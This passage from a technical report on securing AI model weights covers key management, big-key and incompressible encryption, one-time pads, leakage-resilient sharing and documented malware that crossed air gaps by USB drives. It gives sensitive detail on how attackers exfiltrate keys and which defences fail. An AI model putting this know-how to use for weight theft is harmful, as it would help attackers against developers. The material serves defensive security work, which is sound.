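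The weak point is again the wrapping key. If one wrapping key protects all 1,000 data keys, a thief who has the wrapped keys needs only that key's 32 bytes to open everything. The same problem arises if the developer derives all the data keys from one master key.

Encrypting copies with different data keys helps only if the thief holds a different copy from the one whose key leaked. Similarly, if each site has its own wrapping key, a key leaked from one site can't be used to decrypt backups at another.

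The fourth level in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gives each compartment of secret research its own keys, its own rules for using them and, where feasible, its own key service. Someone who obtains one compartment's keys cannot decrypt another's files. This separation is more useful for research than for weights, because different compartments hold different secrets.

### What changing a key protects

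Operators use "rotation" for two operations. Rotating the wrapping key, as the developer did in the earlier example of two thefts, leaves the weights and the data key unchanged. To rotate the data key, the developer has to decrypt the weights and encrypt them again under a new key, which takes much longer for a large model with many copies.

A developer can change the data key and destroy all its own copies of the old one, including backups and wrapped copies. Whether this protects the weights depends on when the thief copied the key and when they copied the ciphertext.

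| | Ciphertext copied before the change | Ciphertext copied after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Key copied before the change** | The thief can read the weights | The thief cannot read the weights |
| **Key copied after the change** | The thief cannot read the weights | The thief can read the weights |

Rotation protects data when the stolen key and the stolen ciphertext come from different periods. If the developer keeps the old key to read old backups, a thief who breaks in after the rotation may be able to steal that key too and decrypt ciphertext from before the rotation.

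Once malicious software has copied a key, changing the key does not protect data already encrypted under it, even if the software has not finished sending its copy. If a channel needs two years to send a key and the developer changes keys every year, the software can keep sending the old key after the change, and the thief can then use it to decrypt any old ciphertext they have. The change protects only copies of the weights that the developer encrypts under later keys.

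The new key must also be independent of the old one. Some systems calculate each new key from the previous one, so a thief who knows the method and has one key can work out all the later ones. Barker and Barker forbid this practice for US government applications.

### How often to change keys

For data in storage, Barker and Barker suggest a limit on how much data each key encrypts, not a period in months or years. They also suggest keeping the key for as long as the owner needs the data. For a wrapping key that protects stored keys, the limit is on the number of keys it wraps.

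The suggested maximum lifetime is about two years for keys that prove a person's or machine's right to do something, and one to three years for private signing keys. These limits are based mainly on the risk that someone will get access to a key, which grows the longer the key is in use, and less on the strength of the cipher. They are rough guides, and operators should generally use shorter periods for more sensitive data.

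But changing keys too often has risks. Each time the developer re-encrypts the weights, some machine holds the readable weights, the old key and the new key. Barker and Barker warn that frequent changes may expose keys more often if people distribute the keys by hand. This could affect a company that sends encrypted drives between Weight Enclaves every day and has couriers carry the keys separately.

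A developer should change the data key whenever it learns that someone has copied the ciphertext, and also on a schedule, because it may never notice the theft. Barker and Barker call an undetected compromise the worst kind, and a key leaked through a covert channel may well go undetected.

### When a key or credential leaks

Barker and Barker require the owner of a key to stop encrypting with it after a suspected leak. The owner may still use an affected data key to decrypt existing data under controlled conditions, because it might otherwise lose its own files. If the affected key is a private key that signs data or proves identity, or a key that grants permission, the owner must destroy it immediately.

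The draft also tells owners to destroy a symmetric key used to wrap stored keys as soon as they suspect a leak. An operator who followed this literally would lose every data key that existed only in wrapped form. This may be a mistake, since the draft allows owners to continue unwrapping with the private key of a public-key pair used for the same purpose. It is safer to unwrap the data keys, re-encrypt the weights under new ones, and then destroy the old wrapping key.

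An operator can cancel a stolen credential such as an administrator's login, much as Microsoft invalidated its signing key, but cancelling a data key has no effect on a stolen copy of the weights.

Credentials can also expire automatically. At their third level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues replace permanent administrator rights with temporary rights for a specific task. A 256-bit login token that expires after ten minutes would take just over four minutes to leak at one bit per second, leaving the thief less than six minutes to use it. At a third of a bit per second, the token would expire before it had fully leaked, whereas a data key would keep its value however slow the channel was.

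Cancelling a stolen login doesn't undo what the thief has already done with it. If the key service's log shows that the thief used the login to unwrap a data key, the operator has to treat that data key as leaked too. Software that steals logins may also steal their replacements, so the operator has to find and remove that software before issuing new ones.

### Destroying the key

Destroying every copy of the data key before it leaked would have made the contractor's stolen backup permanently unreadable. Destroying the key also helps when a developer retires a model but cannot be sure it has found all the old backups, because a 32-byte key is easier to destroy than every copy of a 70-gigabyte file is to track down.

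An ordinary delete command may leave a key's data in place, and Barker and Barker note that overwriting it several times may be necessary. A key that stays in the same part of memory for a long time can also leave a lasting physical trace. They mention frequently refreshed key shares as a way to reduce this problem.

The developer also needs an inventory of every key and where its copies are, because one forgotten backup of a key keeps all the old ciphertext readable. Records of a destroyed key are worth keeping because, if the developer later discovers that the key had leaked, the records can show which copies of the weights it opened.

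The final table compares what each measure does about a leaked data key, wrapping key or credential.

| Measure | Leaked data key | Leaked wrapping key | Leaked credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSM for the wrapping key | Little protection, because the data key leaves the module | Makes a leak much less likely | Thief may be able to ask the module to unwrap keys |
| Secure element in the accelerator | Makes a leak from the server much less likely | No effect | No effect |
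| Threshold cryptography, three of five | No effect while the data key is whole in memory | Thief needs three shares | One shareholder's login is not enough |
| Dual authorization | No effect after an approved release | Prevents one person from exporting the key | One person's login is not enough |
| Separate keys for each copy or site | Opens only ciphertext under that key | Opens only that site's wrapped keys | Helps only if access rights are separate too |
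| Changing the wrapping key | No effect | Protects only data keys created later | No effect |
| Changing the data key and re-encrypting | Protects only later copies | Protects only later copies, and only with a new wrapping key | Needed if the thief has unwrapped the data key |
| Destroying every copy of the key | Works only before the leak | Works only before the leak | Ends access if servers also reject the credential |
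| Cancellation or expiry | Cannot stop decryption of a stolen copy | Cannot stop the unwrapping of stolen keys | Ends further access |

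## Encryption built so that a small leak is not enough

Hardware modules, key shares and regular key changes make a data key harder to steal or limit what it can decrypt, but the key is still only 32 bytes. Some cryptographers have instead tried to make the secret so large that malicious software could read it but not send it out fast enough to be useful.

### A key that fills a disk

In a 2013 conference talk, Adi Shamir, who invented the secret-sharing method described earlier, suggested assuming that undetected malware is already inside the computer but can send data out only very slowly. *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Kane and Rogaway, 2016) quotes him as saying of the file containing Coca-Cola's secret, "I want that file to be a terabyte".

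A recipe is an awkward example, because people have to read it in its short form, and malicious software can copy that form and ignore any filler. The same is true of an AI model's training recipe. The idea suits keys better, because only machines use them and every part of a key can be random.

Research on such keys goes back to 2006, when Stefan Dziembowski and a team including Giovanni Di Crescenzo independently proposed the bounded-retrieval model. In this model, the attacker may run any program on a secret key of k bits, including one that selects, combines or compresses parts of the key, but receives at most ℓ bits of output. The encryption must remain secure despite this leak.

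A large key is not enough by itself. *Defending Against Key Exfiltration* (Bellare and Dai, 2017) gives the example of a system that encrypts data with a 256-bit hash of a huge key. (A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output that looks random.) Malicious software can compute the same hash and send out the 256 bits.

### How big-key encryption works

Bellare, Kane and Rogaway avoid this problem by using a different small part of the big key for each file:

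1. The owner fills a disk with random bits, which become the big key.
2. To encrypt a file, a program picks a new random number of 128 to 256 bits, called the selector.
3. A hash function turns the selector into a list of p positions in the big key.
4. The program reads the bits at those positions.
5. It hashes these bits together with the selector to get a short working key, and encrypts the file with that key in the ordinary way.
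6. It stores the selector beside the ciphertext and erases the working key.

To decrypt the file, a machine with the big key reads the selector, looks up the same positions and calculates the same working key. The selector doesn't have to be secret.

Suppose malicious software has sent out ℓ bits of information about the big key before the program picks the selector. The thief's chance of guessing all p bits is then about

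2^(−p × w(ℓ/k))

Here w(λ) measures how hard each bit is to guess when the fraction λ of the key has leaked:

w(λ) = −log₂(1 − x), where H(x) = 1 − λ

Here H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), and x is the smaller of the two solutions. If a tenth of the key has leaked, x is about 0.32 and w is about 0.55. With a one-terabyte key and 500 positions, the thief's chance is about 2^−274, which is smaller than the chance of guessing a 256-bit key. If half the key has leaked, w falls to 0.168 and the chance rises to 2^−84.

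Leaking 100 gigabytes takes about five years at five kilobits per second and about 25,000 years at one bit per second.

The formula is complicated because copying part of the key is not the attacker's best strategy. Bellare and colleagues show this with a seven-bit key and software that can send four bits to the thief. If the software sends the first four bits of the key, the thief can guess a randomly chosen key bit correctly 79 per cent of the time. But an error-correcting code provides 16 seven-bit patterns such that every possible key differs from one of them in at most one place. If the software instead uses its four bits to identify the pattern nearest the key, the thief is right 87.5 per cent of the time. A designer who assumed simple copying would put the thief's chance in the terabyte example at 2^−431, which is far too low.

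The main drawback is storage, because every site that loads the model needs the big key, which is far too large for a typical hardware security module. Reading a few hundred positions takes little time, and Bellare and Dai reduced the number further by using all the data each disk read returns. For a 100-gigabyte key with a tenth leaked and a security target of 2^−128, they needed 43 reads of 512 bytes instead of 271 reads of one bit. These reads add almost nothing to the time it takes to load a 70-gigabyte model.

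The disk space taken up by a big key can also store useful data. Moran and Wichs, in *Incompressible Encodings*, show how to build the key out of data such as a film collection or a copy of Wikipedia. The encoding is only slightly longer than the data, and even someone who has the original data can't compress it much. If the key were just the films themselves, malicious software could send the thief a list of titles to download. An AI developer might use a public collection of training text in the same way.

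### Malicious software on the loading machine

The security guarantee covers only leaks that happen before the program picks the selector. Bellare and colleagues state that the leak happens once, at the beginning, and can't depend on any ciphertext. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the encryption software. They aimed to hinder mass surveillance, in which an agency plants malicious software on many computers to collect their keys and read their messages.

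In the hypothetical theft described earlier, a contractor copies the encrypted weights in January and malicious software leaks the key in August. That theft doesn't fit these assumptions, because the selector is stored beside the weights and the contractor has it by January. In August the software can calculate the working key by reading the positions in the terabyte key that the selector points to, or it can copy the working key from memory when the developer loads the model. Either way, it only has to send out 32 bytes rather than the whole terabyte key.

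The big key helps if the software leaks key material before the contractor steals the encrypted copy. Suppose the software leaks what it can in January and the developer then removes the software. In March the developer encrypts a new copy with a new selector, and in August the contractor steals it. A tenth of a big key leaked in January would not be enough to decrypt that copy, but a 32-byte wrapping key would be, unless the developer had changed it in the meantime.

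A big key therefore works better as a replacement for the wrapping key than for the data key. It would also improve the earlier idea of dividing a model into 1,000 separately encrypted files, all of which one short wrapping key could still open. If a big key replaced that wrapping key, the software would have to send all 1,000 working keys, which takes about three days at one bit per second. With 1.2 million files of 58 kilobytes each, sending the keys would take almost ten years at that rate, but only 17 hours at five kilobits per second. Each load of the model would then need about 52 million reads from the big key.

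Tampered encryption software is a more serious problem. *(Im)Possibility of Symmetric Encryption against Coordinated Algorithm Substitution Attacks and Key Exfiltration* (Colombo and Vizár, 2025) proves that no symmetric encryption scheme can by itself withstand an attacker who both replaces the encryption code and leaks information about the key. In big-key encryption, for example, malicious code could use the same selector every time, so the attacker would need to leak only one set of bits to open every file encrypted afterwards. The paper also describes a scheme that resists both attacks, but it needs random numbers from an outside source that the user can verify. An isolated facility would have to bring that source inside or let random numbers in from outside.

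### Big keys for logins

A big key may be more useful for logging in than for decrypting weights. Bellare and Dai describe a login scheme in which an administrator carries a 100-gigabyte secret on a USB stick. The server sends a new challenge at each login, and answering it requires the secret. If malware leaked one answer, a thief could not use it for the next challenge. To log in later without the stick, the thief would need about ten gigabytes of the secret. Leaking that much at five kilobits per second would take about six months. In a preliminary test, a login took a few seconds.

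This would protect the administrator's login to a key service, but it would not stop malicious software from misusing a session while the stick is plugged in.

Big keys can't protect signatures in the same way. Software that can read a signing key can forge a signature and send that out instead of the key. If Microsoft's signing key had been a terabyte long, an intruder with access to it could still have forged short login tokens and sent those out. But the intruder would have had to forge a separate token for each account, and couldn't have forged more after losing access.

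### A 16-kilobyte key in OpenSSH

OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, uses a smaller version of the big-key approach. Since *release 8.1* in 2019, it has encrypted private keys in memory while they are not in use, with an encryption key derived from 16 kilobytes of random data called a prekey.

The purpose is to stop side-channel attacks that read a computer's memory with some errors. The developer Damien Miller, quoted by Packt Hub, explained that an attacker has to recover the whole prekey very accurately before trying to decrypt anything. If one bit in 10,000 is wrong, a stolen 256-bit key usually has no errors, but a stolen prekey has about 13. There are too many possible combinations for an attacker to find and correct 13 errors by trial and error.

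The protection is much weaker against malicious software that can read memory exactly. Such software can derive the short encryption key and send that, as in Bellare and Dai's example. It can also wait until OpenSSH decrypts a private key for use. Miller hoped to remove the feature within a few years, once hardware became safer.

### Making the thief keep the whole ciphertext

Another approach is to enlarge the ciphertext instead of the key. Dziembowski (2006), in *On Forward-Secure Storage*, considers a virus on a machine that holds a five-gigabyte ciphertext. The virus can do any calculation on the ciphertext but can send only one gigabyte to a thief, who later gets the key. The thief could then decrypt whatever part they had saved if the encryption were ordinary, but would learn essentially nothing with Dziembowski's method. The order matters here too, because, as Dziembowski notes, an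 intruder who already has the key when they reach the ciphertext can simply decrypt it.

*Incompressible Cryptography* (Guan, Wichs and Zhandry, 2022) developed a version for public-key encryption. The sender generates a long random string and uses a secret setting to calculate a pad from it. The pad is a string of random-looking bits that hides the message. The ciphertext contains the long string, the hidden message and an encrypted copy of the setting. A thief who threw away much of the long string can't calculate the pad, even if they later learn the key.

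This hardly hinders someone who wants one particular model. The contractor's copy of the weights took up 70 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card and is easy to keep for seven months. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations have ten terabytes of storage or vastly more. They hope to make it harder to spy on everybody, since even a state could not set aside ten terabytes for each of a billion people. In a later paper, *Multi Instance Randomness* (2023), Guan, Wichs and Zhandry aim to ensure that an agency able to store only 1 per cent of the internet's encrypted traffic can later read only about 1 per cent of the messages, but this does little against a thief who wants frontier weights and knows which file to keep.

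The developer could make the ciphertext much larger. A petabyte would take three months to copy at one gigabit per second, long enough for somebody to notice. But if the loading machine had to read the whole file at one gigabyte per second, each load would take almost 12 days.

Incompressible encryption is more useful when a thief gets only part of a file and each part has some value on its own. An RSA employee stopped the transfer of the SecurID file about halfway through. With the key, the thieves could have extracted millions of seeds from half of an ordinary encrypted file, but nothing useful from half of an incompressible one. The benefit is smaller for a model's weights, because half of them would be of little use even when decrypted.

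The extra length can now be mostly avoided, because Branco, Döttling and Dujmović, in *Rate-1 Incompressible Encryption from Standard Assumptions*, give a scheme whose ciphertexts are hardly longer than the message. More recently, Yogev and Ben-David (2025), in *Incompressible Encryption with Everlasting Security*, proved that incompressible encryption can remain secure even if the thief later gains both the key and unlimited computing power. They also found that any sufficiently strong public-key encryption already meets this definition if its security settings are high enough, which they take as a sign that the definition may not capture how efficient such schemes should be. Their result protects only against a thief who kept too little of the ciphertext, so it would not help a developer if someone else already has the whole file.

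### Weights combined with a random pad

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, sets out the argument behind bandwidth caps, which is that if only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than ten gigabytes of anything. This argument fails when the encrypted weights are already outside, because a thief then needs only the short key. A developer can make it hold again by using a key as long as the weights.

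To do so, the developer generates a truly random pad of 70 gigabytes and combines it with the weights bit by bit. The result has a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they match:

| | |
|---|---|
| Weights | 10110010 |
| Pad | 01101100 |
| Masked weights | 11011110 |

Combining the masked weights with the pad again recovers the original weights. Without the pad, the masked weights reveal nothing, because any model of the same size could produce them with the right pad. This is the one-time pad, one of the few ciphers that even unlimited computing power can't break.

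If the developer keeps the two parts in different places, a thief has to steal both. Malicious software with access to the pad would need 3.5 years to send it at five kilobits per second, as long as it would take to send the weights. The software can't compress the pad, because random data has no patterns. It could halve the time by sending only the first four bits of each byte, but the thief would then get a less precise version of each weight.

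The pad can be slightly shorter than the file. *Universal Encryption of Individual Sequences Under Maximal Leakage* (Merhav, 2025) restates Claude Shannon's result that perfectly secret encryption needs at least as many bits of key as the data contains bits of information. A developer could therefore compress the weights first and use a pad as long as the compressed file. But no method can provide this kind of secrecy for the weights with a 32-byte key.

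The pad doubles the storage from 70 to 140 gigabytes, and the developer has to guard it as carefully as the weights. Each model also needs a new pad. If two versions of a model share a pad, a thief with both masked files can combine them to cancel the pad and reveal how the versions differ.

However, the developer can change both parts without reassembling the weights, which is impossible with an ordinary data key. It generates a third random string, combines it with each part separately, and then destroys the string and the old parts. An attacker who steals the masked file before the change and the pad after it cannot combine them to recover the weights.

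The machine that runs the model still has to combine the two parts. Malicious software there can read the weights, but it has no short key to send. It can try to compress the weights instead, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that heavy compression makes the theft faster and more likely to succeed. Leaking the compressed weights would take less than 3.5 years, but still much longer than leaking a key.

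A developer can easily bring the small secret back by accident. A random pad is inconvenient to generate and store, so the developer may calculate it from a 32-byte seed instead. Anyone who learns the seed can then calculate the whole pad. Ordinary random number generators also start from a short seed, so a pad can have this weakness even if the developer didn't intend to take a shortcut. Encrypting the pad for a backup, or to send it over a network, creates another short key that opens any copy of the encrypted pad. To avoid creating that key, the developer would have to carry the pad on guarded drives or send it over a link that no outsider can record.

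The table compares what malicious software has to send so that a thief can read a stolen copy of the 70-gigabyte model.

| Protection | What the software sends | At 5 kilobits per second | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption | 32-byte data key | 0.05 seconds | Almost none |
| One-terabyte big key, software gone before encryption | More than 100 gigabytes | More than 5 years | 1 terabyte |
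| One-terabyte big key, software present at loading | 32-byte working key | 0.05 seconds | 1 terabyte |
| Incompressible encryption with a short key | The key, if the thief kept the whole ciphertext | Under a second | Depends on the scheme |
| Random pad, software beside the pad | 70 gigabytes, or 35 for rougher weights | 3.5 or 1.8 years | 70 gigabytes |
| Pad calculated from a seed | 32-byte seed | 0.05 seconds | Almost none |

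### Leaks that never stop

A big key or a random pad protects the weights only while the total leak stays below some limit, and even a slow channel will exceed any limit if it runs long enough. *Leakage-Resilient Computation via Matrix Refreshing* (Dziembowski and Faust, 2026) shows how to keep a secret safe from a leak that continues indefinitely.

The scheme splits each secret bit into two shares, each a list of n bits, and gives one share to each of two separate processors. To recover the secret, one multiplies the lists position by position and adds the products. The secret is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, the shares (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) give 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, so the secret is 1.

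Like the key holders in the earlier example, the processors regularly replace their shares without changing the secret. One picks a random grid of bits, M, that has an inverse, and sends it to the other. The first multiplies its share by M and the second multiplies its share by the inverse, so the changes cancel out. In the example, one choice of M gives the new shares (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which still give 1. Both processors then erase M and the old shares.

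The difficulty was to prove that this is safe even though the replacement itself leaks. With an older and simpler method, an attacker who learned a little from each processor at every replacement could work out the secret after n replacements. For the new method, Dziembowski and Faust prove that after T replacements, each leaking at most λ bits from each processor, an attacker's ability to tell a stored 0 from a stored 1 is at most

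C × T × 2^(6λ − n/9)

C is a constant, and the bound was checked with Lean, a computer proof checker. If the processors replace their shares every second for a year, each leaks one bit every time, and C is small, then shares of about 1,000 bits keep the attacker's advantage below 2^−80. A 256-bit key would then take up about 64 kilobytes. Over the year, each processor would leak about 32 million bits for every bit of the key, far more than the shares contain at any one moment.

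Dziembowski and Faust also show how to calculate with such secrets without putting them back together, but this takes an enormous amount of computation. The work for each logic gate, the smallest step in a computation, grows with the sixth power of n. At the same level of protection, n would be about 3,300, and one gate would take roughly 10^21 bit operations. A machine that performed a million billion operations per second would need about two weeks for that one gate, and decrypting a model's weights takes trillions of gates.

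The proof also requires the two processors to leak separately. Malicious software that controls both can read both shares and send out the 32-byte key. For now, the method is better suited to a device that stores a key and leaks through its power use or radio noise than to a server that loads a model.

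## How air gaps have been crossed in practice and what they still stop

An operator without a big key or a random pad depends more on the air gap. Attackers have crossed air gaps many times, and in the publicly documented cases their malware travelled on USB drives, even though researchers have spent more than a decade describing channels that use radio, sound and power.

### Seventeen frameworks, all on USB drives

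The security company ESET (2021) compared all the publicly known malware built to reach isolated networks. Experts had no agreed definition of such malware, so ESET counted any malware, or set of programs working together, that gives an isolated computer a hidden offline way to communicate with the attacker, either in both directions or only outwards. It found 17 of these, which it called frameworks, from a period of about 15 years. Four came to light in the first half of 2020.

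This definition would have included frameworks that used radio or sound, but ESET found no confirmed or suspected cases. All 17 frameworks used USB drives, attacked Windows computers and were built for some form of espionage. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files or a Windows feature that ran programs automatically when someone plugged in a drive.

Most of the frameworks needed an infected computer on each side of the gap. When an employee plugged a drive into the isolated computer, malware copied stolen files onto the drive without the employee knowing. When someone later plugged the drive into an infected computer with an internet connection, the malware there sent the files to the attacker. In rarer cases, the framework used no connected computer, and a collaborator on site seems to have handled the drives.

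ESET counted frameworks rather than break-ins, so its figures don't show how often such attacks succeed or how much data they get out. AI clusters also mostly run Linux, so the study better describes the threat to an AI company's office computers than the threat to the machines that hold its weights.

### Agent.btz

The best-known case is Agent.btz, a worm that got into the US military's classified networks in 2008. In the official account, *Defending a New Domain*, deputy defence secretary Lynn (2010) wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the worm on a flash drive, which someone plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. A Defense Department news article, *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, adds that the person was using the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Lynn said officials had not thought until then that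 anyone could penetrate their classified networks.

The worm was discovered because it tried to contact its creator (Nakashima 2011, *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*). Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) found it on both SIPRNet and JWICS, the military's secret and top-secret networks (Chesney 2011, *Uncertain Rules of Engagement in Cyberspace*). A program that tries to reach the internet is much easier to spot on a network where hardly anything else does.

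It is unclear whether any data got out. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, explained that the two networks had only very thin connections to the internet. By the CNSS definition, any connection means there was no air gap, but these were so thin that the worm's owners might have been unable to use them, or even to learn where the worm had spread. Some officers who worked on the case doubted that foreign spies were responsible, though Lynn stood by his account.

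So the worm got into the isolated networks, but the isolation may well have stopped data from leaving. The clean-up still took nearly 14 months, and the military banned thumb drives for about 15 months. The general in charge of US Strategic Command, which helped defend the networks, said that after more than a month he still could not find out how many computers were on them.

### Attackers who look for keys

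Some groups that cross air gaps also look for small secrets. Kaspersky's *ProjectSauron* describes a spying operation that infected more than 30 organisations in countries including Russia and Iran. The operation had been running for over four years when Kaspersky noticed it in September 2015. The attackers were especially interested in encryption software that their targets used for official communications, and stole keys from computers and USB sticks.

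In a few cases ProjectSauron also got into isolated networks. It carried data out in a hidden area of several hundred megabytes on USB drives that the organisation already recognised, so software that blocked unknown drives did not stop it. Three hundred megabytes holds more than nine million 256-bit keys, or 15,000 copies of a 20-kilobyte training recipe, but a 70-gigabyte model would need 234 trips. Kaspersky doesn't say whether any of the stolen keys came from isolated machines.

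ESET later described two sets of tools from a group called GoldenJackal, which attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and repeatedly attacked a government organisation in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024. One program collected key and certificate files along with ordinary documents. Another took files of any size if their names contained a word such as "pass", "login" or "key", but skipped other files larger than 20 megabytes. Rules like these would find a key saved in a file with an obvious name, but not one that exists only in a server's memory or inside a hardware security module. ESET inferred how files were copied from the isolated computers to the drives, because it never saw the program that did this.

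Kaspersky (2023) reported a worm that spread on removable drives to take data from isolated systems in Eastern Europe. TechRadar's *Dangerous new malware can crack encrypted USB drives* described attacks on governments in the Asia-Pacific region, in which someone had tampered with the software that unlocks encrypted drives, which organisations use to move files to and from isolated machines. The encryption protects the files if a thief takes the drive, but not if the unlocking software is malicious. An AI company that moves weights on encrypted drives has the same weakness on both the sending and receiving machines.

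The newest case is Ruby Jumper, a campaign the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) attributes it to a group backed by North Korea. The campaign's tools use removable drives to carry commands into isolated networks and stolen data out. Park names no isolated victim, so the campaign is good evidence that states still build such tools but weaker evidence that these tools worked.

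### Never used, or never noticed?

No public case shows malicious software sending a key out of an isolated computer by sound, light, heat or radio. ESET mentions alleged sightings of such attacks, but no one has publicly analysed any of them. Laboratories keep finding more possible channels, most recently USB power signals, which Ahmed (2026) reported in October in *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*.

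*Spycatcher*, the memoir of former MI5 officer Peter Wright, describes an older side-channel attack. Wright wrote that in 1956 British intelligence bugged the cipher room of the Egyptian embassy in London and used the sound of the cipher machine's wheels to work out part of its daily setting, which served as the key. The attack required a microphone in the room.

The lack of modern cases could mean that nobody has used these channels or that nobody has caught them. Security companies find much of their malware through reports that their products send back, and isolated computers send no reports. ESET calls this a significant blind spot. A framework that uses drives usually also infects a connected computer, where those products can detect it, but malware with a radio channel might never infect a connected computer.

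The sample is also small. If one framework in ten used a physical channel such as radio or sound, a random sample of 17 would still contain none of them about 17 per cent of the time. If investigators were also ten times less likely to discover those frameworks, the chance of finding none would rise to 83 per cent.

ESET knows about three of the 17 frameworks only from Vault 7, a leak of CIA documents, and has never found a sample of them. This confirms that investigators miss some tools. These three also used USB drives, and since how hard a tool is to detect doesn't affect whether it turns up in a leak, they are especially useful evidence that undetected tools rely on drives too. Three is too few to be sure, but the simplest explanation is that drives have worked well enough. They are much faster than most hidden channels and need no receiver nearby, so attackers have had little reason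 to use anything else.

### The dispute over shielding

The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues for their RAND report disagreed about how to handle emissions. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether shielded and soundproofed facilities were necessary or worth the cost. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against states. The report doesn't give the number of experts on each side.

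Another reason for scepticism, besides the lack of known attacks, is that an attacker who can get both malicious software and a nearby receiver into place probably has somebody in the building who could carry out a drive instead. Shielding would then block only the harder route. RAND's own panel ranked human sources as the greatest threat to insights, and ESET advises defenders to block the methods attackers already use before turning to theoretical ones.

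The intelligence specialists can reply that the known attacks happened in places where people still carried ordinary drives across the gap. If an AI facility strictly controls its drives, attackers have more reason to try every other route. Attacks that exploit equipment's emissions have become much cheaper since the Second World War, and the most capable states could afford them anyway.

States also put considerable effort into getting close to a target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Australian agents who posed as aid workers in 2004 and bugged East Timor's cabinet room during oil negotiations, and a 2015 report that the NSA had intercepted network equipment on its way to Syria and planted malware in it. A receiver could reach a data centre in the same way. RAND lists shielding among the measures that take a long time to prepare, so a company that waited for the first public case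 before starting work on it might finish years too late.

The sceptics are right that controlling drives should come before shielding. An unshielded building with strict control of drives is safer than a shielded one where staff can plug in anything. Once a company has dealt with drives and expects a determined state to attack it, the intelligence specialists have the better argument, because a 32-byte key can get out through almost any remaining gap. Cost is also a weaker objection for AI companies than for most. MIRI estimated that the parts for its own physical defences would cost no more than half a per cent of the price of the racks.

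A company could start by shielding the machines that hold keys. RAND suggests shielded rooms or racks for key servers as well as for training clusters and meeting rooms. Shielding only the key servers would be cheaper, but it would leave the data key exposed on any server that loads the weights without a secure element.

### What an air gap still removes

Even if small leaks persist, an intruder behind an air gap loses much of what a connected network would offer.

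An air gap makes bulk copying much harder. In the earlier example, a contractor with an internet connection copied a 70-gigabyte model in about nine minutes. Across an air gap, the amount that can be copied out depends on which drives leave the building. An ordinary one-terabyte drive can hold 14 copies of that model, and writing each copy takes about 12 minutes at 100 megabytes per second. An operator who lets such drives out without inspection loses most of the air gap's benefit against bulk copying.

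The intruder also loses live control. About half of the frameworks ESET studied could not receive commands, so the attackers had to decide in advance which files to take. GoldenJackal could send programs in, but slowly. A drive had to bring out a description of the isolated computer, go back in with the program the attackers had chosen, and then return with any results. A series of 20 commands, each based on the result of the last, might take an afternoon on a connected network, but would take four weeks at one round trip per working day.

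An air gap also makes it harder to repeat a theft. Storm-0558 could try to get back in by email, but an attacker outside an air gap needs another drive to cross it or a receiver still in place. This protection fails if malicious software remains inside with a working channel.

The last advantage applies to secrets that work only on a live system, such as logins, because an outsider who steals one cannot reach the isolated server to use it.

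The table shows how much each of these matters for the three kinds of small secret.

| What the air gap hinders | Data key | Training recipe | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk copying | Very important, because it keeps the ciphertext inside | Important for code and logs, but not for a short description | Unimportant |
| Live remote control | Less important if the key is in a predictable place | Important, because the attacker cannot search for the right files | Very important, because using a login takes a live session |
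| Easy repetition | Important only if the operator changes keys and re-encrypts | Important while the recipe is still changing | Important if the credential expires |
| Use of the secret from outside | No protection once the ciphertext is out | No protection | Strong protection, unless a connected system accepts the same credential |

### What isolation costs

Isolation slows research because somebody has to check every software library, dataset and result that crosses the gap. If 100 researchers each lose half a day a week waiting for files, the company loses the work of ten people. Related rules in RAND's security levels slow research further. The fourth level bans AI coding assistants that send code to an outside company, and the fifth allows no exceptions to its operating rules, even when systems are down.

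Isolation can also weaken security. The company loses the automatic reports through which security vendors discover new malware, so it has to do more of its own monitoring. Staff may trust the gap too much, as Lynn's officials did before Agent.btz.

Updates are particularly difficult for isolated computers. In the decade before ESET's study, Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files, and an isolated computer gets such a patch only when somebody brings it in. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas warned that an air gap does not stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or careless employees. But carrying the patch in by hand uses the same route as nearly all the known attacks.

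An operator therefore has to choose how often to take that risk. If each delivery has a one in 1,000 chance of bringing in something malicious, weekly deliveries give a 5.1 per cent chance of an infection over a year, and monthly ones 1.2 per cent. With monthly deliveries, however, a flaw stays open for an average of two weeks after the patch comes out, and attackers can study the patch to learn how the flaw works.

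Better handling can reduce the risk of each delivery. At RAND's fifth level, two people carry out every transfer between isolated compartments, check the drive and its contents before and after, and confirm that the receiving system has imported only what they intended. An operator could also bring updates in on write-once discs and destroy the discs inside. Malware could still get in on a disc, but it could not use the same disc to carry data out, as the frameworks ESET analyzed relied on doing with their drives. Research results still have to leave on some medium, and an inspector is unlikely to notice 32 random bytes in a gigabyte of results.
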